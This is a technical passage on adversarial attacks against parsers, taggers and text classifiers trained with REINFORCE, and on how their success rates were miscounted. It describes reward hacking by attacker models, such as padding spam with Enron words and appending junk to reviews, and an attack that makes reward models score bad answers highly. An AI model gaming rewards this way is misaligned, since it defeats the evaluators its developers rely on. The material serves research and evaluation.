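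The diversity measure also ignores which wrong head each parser chose, even though the agreement score accepts a wrong head only when B and C make the same mistake. Suppose the correct head of a word is *sold*. If B and C both choose *investors*, the agreement score counts *investors* as correct. If B chooses *investors* and C chooses *small*, they disagree, so the word can't count as a clear error by A.

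Shayegh, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Error Diversity Matters*, draw this distinction for dependency parsers. Expertise diversity means that parsers fail on different words, and error diversity means that they fail in different ways on the same word. Their own measure, society entropy, covers both. For each word, they take the share p(a) of parsers that choose each head a, compute

−Σ p(a) log p(a)

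and average over all words. With two parsers, a word contributes 0 if they agree and log 2, about 0.69, if they don't. The measure needs no correct trees, but on its own it would favour parsers that disagree because they are bad, so Shayegh and colleagues add it to a score for accuracy.

Groups of three to five parsers, chosen using the combined score, voted on each word's head. Over repeated trials, they reached an average UAS of 67.1%, compared with 66.3% for groups chosen using an older measure based only on right and wrong predictions, and 65.2% for groups chosen by accuracy alone. The parsers were trained without annotated trees, and the best single parser in the pool reached about 64%. The gain may be smaller for strong parsers, which have less room for improvement.

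### When B and C make the same mistake

Agreement between parsers is evidence of parse quality. Berzak and colleagues looked at heads that an annotator had accepted from a parser but that differed from the human-based tree. An independent judge preferred the human version about 78% of the time when only one of the two parsers had proposed the head, and 58% when both had.

*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) found a similar pattern with 96 parsers that had learned a small artificial grammar without seeing any trees. Parsers that agreed with the others more often tended to produce a larger share of valid trees, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Those parsers ranged from almost useless to perfect, so good and bad ones were easier to tell apart than parsers that all score between 93% and 96%.

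But parsers can also agree because they share a weakness. The parser that Gardner and colleagues tested tended to attach a phrase to the same word regardless of the phrase's content. If B and C both attach *urgency* to *talks* in *They demanded talks with great urgency*, and A correctly attaches it to *demanded*, the attacker gets full credit on that word for an error A didn't make. Attachment errors are especially likely to coincide because often only two heads are plausible, so a parser that misses the right one will usually choose the other.

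If A makes the same mistake as B and C, all three agree and the score does not count the error. Han and colleagues trained all three parsers on the Penn Treebank, so any oddity in its annotation could lead all of them to make the same mistake.

Training the attacker makes false successes more likely than they would be on ordinary text. The attacker gets the same reward when B and C make the same mistake as when only A is wrong, and it learns to write more of the sentences that are rewarded. If B and C occasionally share a mistake, the attacker can therefore learn to trigger it often. A low rate of shared errors on newspaper sentences doesn't guarantee a low rate on the attacker's sentences.

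Research on large language models suggests that it can be hard to find models that are both accurate and independent in their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have given 33%. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. If parsers behave similarly, better references will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

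Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't show which one. Multiple-choice legal questions are very different from parse trees, but judges could also agree on the wrong head when an attachment has two plausible ones.

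### When a sentence has two valid parses

*The board discussed the merger in March* can mean that either the discussion or the merger took place in March. If A attaches *March* to *merger* and both references attach it to *discussed*, this is scored as an error although no parser is wrong. McKeeman faced the same problem with compilers, because two compilers can differ while both obey the standard. He could filter out such cases by checking for undefined behaviour. A rough equivalent for parsing would be to ignore any word for which B or C scores two heads almost equally.

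Disagreement between human annotators gives some idea of how often the correct tree is open to dispute. Berzak and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators independently analyse 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank, with a reviewer correcting each version. The pairs agreed on only 94.2% of heads, which leaves about 1.4 disputed heads in a sentence of average length. Some of these disagreements are mistakes rather than real ambiguities. *THIVLVC* (2026), a study of Latin parsing, points out that ambiguity also affects ordinary evaluation, because a treebank records one analysis per sentence and a parser loses points for choosing another plausible one.

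Ambiguity is also a reason not to require B and C to return identical trees. Kemal and Lieck combined the outputs of eight parsers by having them vote either on whole trees or on individual phrases. On average, 86.7% of the trees were valid with whole-tree votes and 93.3% with phrase votes. In one group the gap was wider, 61.6% against 88.7%, because good parsers had split their votes between equally valid trees. Han and colleagues' score has the same advantage as the phrase vote if f compares trees head by head, because B and C can then differ on one ambiguous phrase and still serve as a check on the rest of the sentence.

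Different annotation schemes can create disagreements that look like ambiguity. Training B and C on separate treebanks would make them more independent, but one might then treat *am* as the head in *I am a writer* while the other chose *writer*. *CAIT* reports a milder case from comparing its parser with Stanza, which follows a more standard scheme. The *CAIT* parser labelled *his* in *his coffee* as a determiner, not a possessive, because its training data often did so. *CAIT* uses such disagreements to find inconsistencies in the annotation. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025), which presents a collection of annotated Tagalog news, describes a similar review of the places where annotators disagreed with a parser trained on their annotations. In both projects people checked the disagreements, whereas Han and colleagues' attacker is rewarded for a disagreement without such a check.

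### Language models as judges

A large language model could replace B and C or settle their disagreements, but asking one to write out the whole structure is risky. *Scoring Both Directions* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models on producing a detailed graph of a sentence's meaning. Opus matched the reference graph exactly for 1.4% of sentences and Sonnet for 0.6%, compared with 50.5% for ACE, a parser built on a hand-written grammar. Much of the gap came from naming the parts of the graph, which a dependency parser doesn't have to do. But even between correctly named parts, Opus recovered 84% of the links and Sonnet 74%, while ACE recovered 95%.

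Language models do better with narrower questions. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave only 12.4% of words the right head when asked to parse sentences with no examples in the prompt. Other models have done far better with different prompts, so much of that failure probably reflects the set-up. But on 20 sentences with an ambiguous prepositional phrase, the older GPT-4 judged the parse correctly 95% of the time when the prompt pointed to the ambiguity. In a separate test on 100 sentences, having a model repeatedly criticise and repair existing parses raised their labelled attachment score from 76.3% to 84.9%.

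These results suggest asking a language model only about the words on which A differs from B and C, and having it choose between the competing heads. The prompt could also let it answer that both heads are acceptable, which the agreement score can't show. The test used only twenty sentences, too few to establish how reliable such a judge would be, and the attacker's sentences are stranger than those.

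The judge also has to be at least as good as the parser it judges. Kim and colleagues found that a language model judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted errors that it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. Reference parsers from 2016 and 2018 would similarly underrate a modern biaffine parser built on a pretrained language model, and the victim would be right in many of the disagreements. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. For an attack on a parser, that means having people annotate a sample of the rewritten sentences without seeing any parser's output.

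## Training the sequence-to-sequence attacker

Han and colleagues first trained their attacker to restore damaged sentences from the Penn Treebank. They then trained it by trial and error to rewrite sentences in ways that earned a high reward. The reward combined the agreement score of the three parsers with two measures of sentence quality.

### Learning to restore a sentence

In the first stage, pretraining, the attacker was a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a damaged input and learns to output the original. Han and colleagues masked each word with a fixed probability, which they don't state, and trained the attacker to fill in the blanks. Given *Stocks kept ___*, for example, it should write *Stocks kept falling*. Training lowers the quantity

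−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x̃)

where x̃ is the damaged sentence and xₜ is word t of the original. This requires plain sentences but no trees. Han and colleagues also describe the noise as acting on the encoder's internal vectors, so they may have masked those and not the words themselves.

The attacker has three layers of LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. An attention mechanism lets the decoder use particular words of the input. Each layer has 1,024 units in the parsing attacker and 512 in the tagging attacker. Pretraining took three epochs, or passes through the training sentences, at a learning rate of 0.001.

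Pretraining matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce sentences that the attacker generates. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sequences, and an attacker with random parameters would generate almost only gibberish. After pretraining, its first outputs are close to real sentences.

Filling in masked words also teaches the attacker to give some probability to other words that fit, such as *rising* in place of *falling*, whereas a network trained only to copy could learn to give nearly all its probability to the exact copy. Reinforcement learning can then favour whichever of these small edits fools the parser. Han and colleagues give only one reason for pretraining, that it helps preserve the meaning of the sentence.

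### Three rewards on different scales

The reward for rewriting a sentence x as x̂ is

s(x, x̂) = α sₚ(x̂) + β s_f(x̂) + γ sₘ(x, x̂)

Here sₚ is the agreement score. The fluency term s_f is the negative of the new sentence's perplexity under GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For a sentence of N words, perplexity is P(x̂)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 174 means that GPT-2's uncertainty about each next word was, on average, equal to that of a choice among 174 equally likely words.

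The meaning term sₘ is BERTScore. It uses vectors from a pretrained language model to match each word of the new sentence with the most similar word of the original, then does the same in the other direction. It combines the two results into a single score, which is 1 for an exact copy.

Han and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.001 for both tasks, and γ to 100 for parsing and 30 for tagging. In the parsing experiment, the attacker's sentences had an average perplexity of 174, for which the fluency term subtracts 0.17 points. The original sentences averaged 156, so the attack increased the penalty by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues later edited sentences at random, which raised perplexity to about 920, but even that would subtract less than one point. The fluency term therefore has little effect unless perplexity is in the thousands.

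BERTScore has far more influence. At a weight of 100, a fall of 0.02 subtracts 2 points. If f, the function that compares two trees, is the share of words with matching heads, the agreement score runs from −1 to 1, so that fall would cancel the largest possible gain. In a 24-word sentence, if only the victim gets one more word wrong, the score rises by 2/24, or about 0.08 points, which a fall of less than 0.001 in BERTScore would cancel.

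The paper doesn't give the scale of f, but an example shows how much depends on it. Suppose the attacker reads *Investors sold their shares quickly* and considers two outputs. One is an exact copy, which all three parsers analyse alike, with a perplexity of 150. The other is *Investors sold quickly their shares*, with a perplexity of 300 and a BERTScore of 0.90, on which the victim alone gives two of the five words the wrong head. These numbers are invented. The total rewards at the parsing weights are:

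| How f counts matching heads | Copy | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| As a share, from 0 to 1 | 98.85 | 89.50 |
| As a number of words | 94.85 | 88.70 |
| As a percentage | −0.15 | 69.70 |

If the reward uses a fraction or a count, the attacker gets a higher reward for leaving the sentence unchanged, but if it uses a percentage, the attacker gets about 70 points more for fooling the parser. A percentage is the most plausible of the three, and researchers usually report UAS that way.

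Even expressing the agreement score as a percentage doesn't fully explain the sentences that the attacker wrote. Zhang and colleagues measured an average BERTScore of 0.80 for parsing, which makes the reward 20 points lower than for an exact copy. Based on the published rates of disagreement between the parsers, and Zhang and colleagues' account of how Han and colleagues counted them, the average agreement score can have risen by at most 16 percentage points. For tagging, where the average BERTScore was 0.88, the loss is 3.6 points and the gain at most 3.2. On average, the attacker would have received a higher reward by copying in both tasks.

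One possible explanation is that the pretrained attacker was poor at copying and three epochs of reinforcement learning were not enough to correct this. Zhang and colleagues may also have computed BERTScore differently, since the score depends on which language model supplies the vectors and whether the user rescales it.

A fourth reward, which the printed formula omits, could also have contributed. The attacker can write only words in its vocabulary and replaces all others with a token for unknown words. An appendix lists a reward to control how often this token appears, with a weight of 500 for parsing and 0 for tagging. If it penalises the share of unknown words, a single one in a 24-word sentence lowers the total reward by about 21 points. The parsing attacker could then increase its reward by replacing a rare surname with a common one, even if the victim parsed both sentences correctly.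 This can't explain the tagging result, though. The definition of f should be in the code that Han and colleagues released, in a repository called structure_adv, and anyone who wants to reuse their weights would need to check it first.

### How REINFORCE changes the attacker

The reward comes from parsers that the attacker treats as black boxes, and it jumps whenever a word changes, so it has no gradient to follow. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the gradient of the attacker's own probabilities instead. The quantity to increase is the expected reward over all training sentences:

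J(Θ) = Σₓ Σ_x̂ P(x̂ | x; Θ) s(x, x̂)

The inner sum runs over every sentence the attacker could write, and Θ stands for the attacker's parameters. The reward for a given sentence doesn't depend on Θ, so only the probability changes. Because ∇P = P ∇log P,

∇J = Σₓ Σ_x̂ s(x, x̂) ∇P(x̂ | x; Θ)
= Σₓ Σ_x̂ P(x̂ | x; Θ) s(x, x̂) ∇log P(x̂ | x; Θ)

The last line is an average over the attacker's outputs, so we can estimate it by sampling a few sentences, multiplying the gradient of each sentence's log probability by that sentence's reward, and averaging the results. This doesn't require differentiating the parsers or listing every possible sentence.

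The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, and every word gets the same reward. If the third word fools the parser and the ninth is nonsense, one update makes both more probable. Training requires many samples to separate the two words' effects on the reward.

An attacker with a single parameter z is enough to follow one update by hand. Suppose it can write only the copy or the rewrite from the example above, and P(copy) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0.405, the copy has a probability of 60%. The slope of log P is then 0.4 for the copy and −0.6 for the rewrite. If the attacker samples each sentence once and f is a share, the estimated gradient is

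½ (98.85 × 0.4 − 89.50 × 0.6) = −7.08

With a step size of 0.01, z falls to 0.335 and the probability of the copy falls to 58.3%, even though the copy had the higher reward. This happens because both rewards are large and positive, so each sample raises the probability of its own sentence, and the less probable sentence gets the larger update. Over many samples this error averages out, because the attacker samples the copy more often. The exact gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 × (98.85 − 89.50) = 2.24, which increases the copy's probability.

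The usual cure is to subtract a baseline, b, from every reward. With the average of the two rewards, 94.175, as the baseline, the copy gets 4.675 and the rewrite −4.675:

½ (4.675 × 0.4 + 4.675 × 0.6) = 2.34

The probability of the copy rises to 60.6%. If f is a percentage, the same calculation gives −17.46, and the probability falls to 55.7%. The scale of f therefore decides whether the attacker learns to attack or to copy. A baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled sentence leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the extra term, b Σ ∇P, is b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero.

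Han and colleagues don't mention a baseline. Without one, the updates would have been very noisy if f was a fraction, because most rewards would have been around 80 or more. If f was a percentage, the agreement and meaning terms would have roughly cancelled out, so a baseline would have mattered less.

Newer algorithms have a baseline built in. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes, samples several outputs for the same input, then subtracts the mean of their rewards from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Multiplying the whole reward by ten would therefore make no difference. But GRPO wouldn't correct the relative weights of the reward's three parts, so a BERTScore weight that is too high would still teach the attacker to copy its input.

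### Training time and access to the victim

Reinforcement learning took another three epochs for each task. Each epoch took about 6 hours for parsing and 22 hours for tagging, or about 18 and 66 hours in total. It is surprising that tagging took longer, since it is the simpler task and its attacker is smaller. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference. One reason may be that the two reference taggers are separate downloadable programs, and calling them for every batch was slow.

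For parsing, Han and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 16 sentences. For tagging, they used batches of 64 sentences, but the paper gives the learning rate as 0.0005 in the main text and 0.00005 in an appendix. The two rates differ tenfold, so someone repeating the experiment would have to try both. Han and colleagues chose their settings by performance on separate development sentences, and tried 20 sizes for the hidden layers. If they did a full parsing run for each size, that search alone would have taken 360 hours.

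The attacker needs the victim and the references only during training, when they must process every sentence it samples. The usual training portion of the Penn Treebank has about 40,000 sentences, so three epochs with one sample per sentence would require about 120,000 parses from the victim and the same number from each reference parser. This would be difficult with a service that charges for each request or limits the number of requests.

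The victim returns only its trees, not its scores or probabilities, which gives the attacker less to learn from. In the earlier example of *Casey hugged Kim*, the correct tree led the runner-up by five points. An edit that cut the lead to one point would earn the attacker no reward, because the tree would stay the same. The attacks on classifiers below use the victim's confidence, so they can reward such partial progress.

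### How the training fails

The agreement score and perplexity depend only on the new sentence. If the reward included only these two, the attacker could find the sentence with the highest reward and output it for every input. Zhang and colleagues call this a "zombie" output. BERTScore prevents it by tying each output to its input, so it is useful even though a parser attack doesn't need to preserve meaning. An early sign of this failure is a drop in the number of distinct outputs per thousand inputs, which can happen while the average reward is still rising.

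Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, met this and other problems in an early attempt to train such an attacker. It rewrote spam emails so that a spam filter would accept them. The filter was a Naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word and ignores word order. The attacker started as an autoencoder, like Han and colleagues' attacker, and Wong used a running average of past rewards as the baseline. The reward was

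λ × (filter's probability of "not spam") + (1 − λ) × (similarity to the original)

Wong trained on 1,717 spam emails with λ between 0.5 and 0.95. In every run, the output got steadily worse, and within one to four epochs it was repetitive and nearly meaningless.

Before the collapse, the attacker learned some sensible edits, such as replacing *medication* and *software* with less suspicious words, but they had little effect on the filter. In one email, *why pay more? get free life insurance* became *why pay us? get your online insurance*, and the probability of "not spam" rose from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Although this is a thirteenfold increase, the absolute change is far too small to affect a reward that also includes similarity. None of the examples Wong shows as promising from this experiment changed the filter's verdict from spam to "not spam".

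Wong describes two other failures that came before the collapse. One was drift in meaning, especially at high values of λ. For example, an email about a lottery win turned into one about health promotions for teenagers. Tracking the similarity term separately from the total reward would reveal this drift.

The other was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score highly without doing what its designer wanted. The genuine emails in the dataset came from staff at the energy company Enron, and the attacker learned to string together words typical of them, such as *hourahead*, *ebiz* and *anderson anderson tiger*. The filter classified the result as genuine with high confidence, and the high reward outweighed the loss of similarity. A parser attacker can similarly exploit its reward by writing sentences that confuse all three parsers.

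Wong suggests that sparse rewards caused the collapse, because the attacker got repeated negative feedback without any indication of what would work better. The baseline may have made this worse. It is a single running average over easy and hard emails, so if the filter gives an email a very high spam probability, every rewrite of it scores below average. REINFORCE then makes each attempt less probable, even the best one, and shifts probability to outputs the attacker hasn't sampled.

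Training on the 171 emails that were hardest for the filter to classify produced better rewrites. One rewrite, which included the phrase *president president ceo*, raised the probability of "not spam" from 0.8% to 98.4%. These runs collapsed too, after several epochs.

### Remedies from text classifiers

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) made REINFORCE work much better in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They attacked two sentiment classifiers, one for film reviews and one for financial news. Their attacker started as a paraphraser built on T5, a large pretrained sequence-to-sequence model from Google, so it could already write fluent, varied sentences.

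At every validation stage, the attacker generated 48 versions of each original sentence, and their average reward became that sentence's baseline. A rewrite of a difficult sentence then only had to score higher than the average attempt at the same sentence.

They also penalised the attacker for drifting away from the paraphraser. The penalty is 0.4 times

log π(x̂ | x) − log ρ(x̂ | x)

averaged over the words of the output, where π is the attacker's probability and ρ is the original paraphraser's. If the attacker gives each word twice the probability that the paraphraser would, the penalty is 0.4 × log 2, or about 0.28. Sentences that the paraphraser would almost never write become expensive, which discourages gibberish.

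The main reward is 35 times the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, up to a maximum of 10. If confidence falls from 95% to 75%, the reward is 7. But the reward is zero if the new sentence fails any of these tests:

- A language model must find less than a 20% chance that it contradicts the original.
- Its similarity to the original must be at least 0.8.
- A model trained to judge grammar must find it acceptable.
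- Its length must be within 30 characters of the original's.
- It must not start or end with an added contrast phrase such as *however* or *nonetheless*.

Roth and colleagues added the last two tests after seeing that, without them, the attacker learned to cut reviews down to a few words and to soften verdicts with *although* or *nonetheless*, regardless of the review's content. During training it also appended phone numbers, padded sentences with *and and and*, switched a word into French and ended reviews with *but why?* The added tests didn't target these other changes, some of which broke the existing rules.

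An attack counted as successful if at least one of 48 candidates passed the tests and changed the classifier's label. The table shows the results for candidates generated by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step.

| Dataset | Paraphraser before training | Attacker after training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Financial news | 11.3% | 88.1% |

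The text gives 61.9% and 82.0% as the best results, but a second table repeats the higher figures, which come from the best of three runs, chosen on validation data. Results varied widely between runs. Training took between 4 and 64 hours on one graphics processor, even though the training sets had fewer than 3,000 sentences. The rates aren't comparable with those of Han and colleagues, whose attacker writes one sentence per input. On average, 19.6 of the 48 candidates succeeded for film reviews and 27.6 for the financial data.

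Many of these successes were probably not errors by the classifier. In a blind check of attacks on 41 financial sentences, three of the authors judged that only 59% kept the original sentiment, whereas the untrained paraphraser kept it every time. One listed attack changed *The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million* into *Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million*, and the classifier switched from negative to neutral. A reader could defend either label. Reinforcement learning had produced sentences that passed the automatic tests but changed the correct answer, much as a parser attacker can produce sentences on which both references are wrong.

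### Which remedies suit a parser

The baseline for each sentence depends only on rewards, so it would work unchanged in a parser attack. It would be useful there because some sentences are much easier to misparse than others. A pretrained paraphraser would also help. It would change the sentence structure more often than Han and colleagues' autoencoder does, but their method allows this because the reference parsers parse every new sentence from scratch.

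The penalty for drift also helps in parsing because the reference parsers are most reliable on ordinary sentences, and an attacker that stays close to a fluent paraphraser will write more of them. It would also have less chance of being rewarded for sentences that confuse all three parsers at once.

The tests need more adapting. Grammar and length matter in both tasks, but the contradiction test was meant to keep the label the same and is a poor check on whether the tree stays the same. *They demanded talks with great urgency* doesn't contradict *They demanded talks with local US commanders*, yet the last phrase attaches to a different word. A more useful test would require B and C to agree on most heads. The ban on contrast phrases has no purpose in parsing, because *however* needs a head like any other word. An equivalent might be a ban on deleting the final full stop. Removing punctuation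 is known to confuse parsers, and an attacker could learn to do it in every sentence, producing real errors that all expose the same weakness.

Giving zero to every sentence that fails a test can recreate the sparse rewards that troubled Wong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, avoided this in an attack on reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. Their attacker, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learned to write bad answers that the victim scored highly. A second reward model served as the reference. If R₁ is the victim's score and R₂ the reference's, the reward was

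R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T
R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold T is the average score of the untrained model's answers to the same prompt, and the constant C is large enough that the second line always gives the smaller reward. An answer below the threshold gets a low reward, but the reward still rises with R₁, so training can still move the attacker toward the threshold. For a parser attacker, a sentence on which parsers B and C disagree too much could similarly get a low reward that rises as they agree more.

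Bukharin and colleagues trained the attacker with a version of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each sample is the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. They first tested the attacker in an artificial setting where a third, larger reward model defined the true quality of every answer. The attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts when they kept the most promising of four answers to each. A word-substitution attack succeeded on 19%, and on none under a stricter definition of success. The attacker's success rates against three leading reward models were above 80%. Some of the bad answers that these models scored highly had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

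The artificial setting also let them check whether disagreement with a reference reliably indicates an error. For ordinary answers it was almost useless, with a correlation of −0.05 with true quality. For the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. If parsers behave similarly, a small difference between A and the references is weak evidence of which is right, and it would be safer to keep only the sentences with the largest differences.

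Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited drift in *RL-ATTACK* by training only about 0.6 million of the attacker's 109.5 million parameters. The attacker is BERT, a language model that predicts masked words, and it replaces up to three words or word pieces per example. The victim is a classifier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Unlike Han and colleagues' attacker, this one also queries the victim during the attack, to find the most influential words and test replacements. It used 13 to 16 queries per example on average.

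The table shows the victim's accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. SNLI and MNLI are standard test collections for this task.

| Test set | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.73% | 2.03% |
| MNLI, same types of text as in training | 3.00% | 0.90% |
| MNLI, other types of text | 2.10% | 0.80% |

Training helped on all three, but the untrained attacker had already brought accuracy below 6%. Most of the damage came from BERT's ordinary word predictions and the search for the best replacement. Chen and colleagues gave similarity no weight in the final reward and didn't require grammatical sentences, and one of their successful attacks only changed *people.* to *peopleg*. They also don't report having people check whether the correct label stayed the same.

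They and Roth and colleagues both tested their attackers before and after reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues compared their attacker with a word-substitution attack, but not with its own pretrained version. Even before reinforcement learning, an autoencoder makes copying mistakes that can be enough to make three parsers disagree, so it isn't clear how much of their attack's success came from the reward and how much from these mistakes.

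## Measuring how often the attack succeeds

Han and colleagues ran the trained attacker on the Penn Treebank test sentences and counted the victim model's errors on the sentences the attacker generated. The measured error rate depends heavily on the formula. For the same attack on the parser, one formula gives errors on 24.1% of words and another gives 5.6%.

### The published rates

Han and colleagues use two success rates. The word-level rate is the percentage of words in the rewritten sentences to which the victim gives the wrong head or tag. The sentence-level rate is the percentage of rewritten sentences with at least one such error. Nobody had annotated the rewritten sentences, so Han and colleagues calculated each rate three times, using reference B's output, reference C's output, and the two combined as the correct answers. As a baseline, they attacked each victim with the one-step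 gradient attack.

The table shows the combined rates, along with the average perplexity under GPT-2.

| Victim | Sentences | Perplexity | Words | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biaffine parser | Unaltered | 156 | 4.6% | 40.7% |
| | Gradient attack | 217 | 11.5% | 67.4% |
| | Trained attacker | 174 | 24.1% | 89.0% |
| Tagger | Unaltered | 156 | 3.2% | 45.7% |
| | Gradient attack | 354 | 6.5% | 71.6% |
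| | Trained attacker | 143 | 14.5% | 89.0% |
| Stack-pointer parser | Gradient attack | 377 | 17.5% | 74.9% |
| | Trained attacker | 245 | 26.2% | 80.1% |

In the last two rows of the table, the parsers swap roles, with the stack-pointer parser as the victim and the biaffine parser as a reference. The trained attacker again beat the gradient attack, so the method works on more than one victim, but its sentences were much less probable than those it generated against the biaffine parser. For the biaffine parser, the paper's text gives the word-level gain over the gradient attack as 13.4 points, but the table gives 24.1 − 11.5 = 12.6.

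### Disagreements counted as errors

Han and colleagues write that they discarded the sentences on which B and C disagree before calculating the combined rates, but it seems they did not. Two parsers tend to agree on easy sentences, so keeping only the sentences on which they agree should usually lower the victim's error rate. Yet the combined rate is higher than both single-reference rates in every row.

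Zhang and colleagues, who include three of the four people behind the original paper, explain why in an appendix to *SHARP*. In the letters used here, the original word-level formula was

1 − s/n

where n is the number of words and s is the number on which A, B and C all agree. Any disagreement therefore counts as a success. Suppose A and B correctly attach *urgency* to *demanded*, and C attaches it to *talks*. The formula counts this as an error by A, although C made it.

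Zhang and colleagues use a/b instead. Here b is the number of words on which B and C agree, and a is the number of those on which A differs. They recalculated the results of the trained attacker:

| Victim | Words, original | Words, corrected | Sentences, original | Sentences, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biaffine parser | 24.1% | 5.6% | 89.0% | 53.8% |
| Tagger | 14.5% | 2.3% | 89.0% | 23.2% |
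| Stack-pointer parser | 26.2% | 13.4% | 80.1% | 24.3% |

Neither paper gives the underlying counts, but it is possible to reconstruct them from the two papers' percentages. For every 100 words that the parsing attacker wrote, all three parsers agreed on 100 − 24.1 = 75.9. The words on which B and C agree are these 75.9 plus the a words on which only A differs, so

a / (a + 75.9) = 0.056

which gives a = 4.5. B and C therefore agreed on about 80 words and disagreed on nearly 20. Of the 24 "successes", nearly 20 were disagreements between the references.

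The single-reference rates split those 20 further. Parser A differed from B on 13.9 words, from C on 19.2 and from at least one of them on 24.1, so it differed from both on 13.9 + 19.2 − 24.1 = 9.0. B and C agreed on 4.5 of these 9.0 words, and all three parsers differed on the other 4.5.

| Agreement on the head | Words per 100 |
|---|---|
| All three parsers agree | 75.9 |
| B and C agree, A differs | 4.5 |
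| A and B agree, C differs | 10.2 |
| A and C agree, B differs | 4.9 |
| All three differ | 4.5 |

The most common "success" was a word on which only C, the less accurate BiST parser, disagreed with the others. These counts are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues report slightly higher single-reference rates for the same attack (14.5% and 19.9%) and may have retrained some of the parsers.

For the tagger, the same arithmetic gives 2.0 words on which A alone differs and 12.5 on which the references disagree. For the stack-pointer parser, it gives 11.4 and 14.8. By the corrected word count, the attack was more than twice as effective against the stack-pointer parser as against the biaffine parser. The original formula shows little of this difference.

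Zhang and colleagues give only the word-level formula for the corrected rate, so the sentence-level figures here assume that they treated sentences the same way. B and C returned identical trees for only about 24% of the parsing attacker's sentences, and A differed on just over half of those, or about 13% of all the sentences. For tagging, B and C agreed completely on about 14% of sentences, and A differed from them on about 3% of the total. The corrected sentence rate therefore describes only the minority of sentences that are easy enough for B and C to agree on.

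Zhang and colleagues didn't recalculate the gradient attack's success rate, but the published rates put an upper limit on the corrected figure. A differed from both references on 3.7 + 10.1 − 11.5 = 2.3 words per 100, so the corrected rate can't exceed about 2.5%, less than half the trained attacker's 5.6%. The correction therefore lowers the trained attacker's success rate but not its relative lead. On unaltered sentences, A differed from both references on 2.2 words per 100, almost the same as under the gradient attack, which mostly made BiST disagree with the other two parsers.

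### What people found

Han and colleagues also had volunteers look for the victim's errors in 50 randomly chosen sentences. The volunteers had studied linguistics and received extra training on annotated sentences from the Penn Treebank. Two labelled the 50 sentences, and a third, more skilled volunteer checked the results.

| Victim | Attack | Words wrong | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
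| Biaffine parser | Gradient attack | 10.8% | 64% |
| | Trained attacker | 18.3% | 72% |
| Tagger | Gradient attack | 1.8% | 16% |
| | Trained attacker | 8.1% | 52% |

For the trained attacker, each of the four human figures lies between the original and corrected automatic figures. In parsing, the corrected word rate is too low because it leaves out the words on which B and C disagree. These words are often hard, and A gets many of them wrong too. The original rate is too high because it counts A as wrong on all of these words.

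Suppose A was wrong on half of the 19.6 words per 100 on which the references disagreed, and on all of the 4.5 on which A alone differed. That gives 14.3 errors per 100 words. The other 4.0 needed to reach 18.3 could come from words on which all three parsers agreed, if they were wrong on about 5% of them. These proportions are invented, but they show that the human figure is compatible with both automatic ones.

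The gradient attack gives more direct evidence of shared errors. A and B disagreed on only 3.7% of words in its sentences, but the volunteers marked 10.8% of A's heads as wrong. If the 50 sentences were typical, A and B made the same mistake on at least 7 words in every 100. Comparing A with B can't detect those errors. But some may not be clear errors, because a gradient attack can produce strings like *I fires a writer*, where even a trained annotator has to guess the intended structure.

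The human figures are the best available estimate of how often the victim was wrong, although seeing the trees from B and C may have influenced the volunteers.

### Errors the victim already made

A parser also makes errors on ordinary sentences, and the attack shouldn't get credit for those. A simple remedy is to subtract the error rate on unaltered sentences, which Zhang and colleagues also recalculated:

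| Victim and measure | Trained attacker | Unaltered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, words, original formula | 24.1% | 4.6% | 19.5 |
| Parser, words, corrected formula | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.9 |
| Parser, sentences, corrected formula | 53.8% | 21.0% | 32.8 |
| Tagger, words, corrected formula | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.6 |
| Tagger, sentences, corrected formula | 23.2% | 12.9% | 10.3 |

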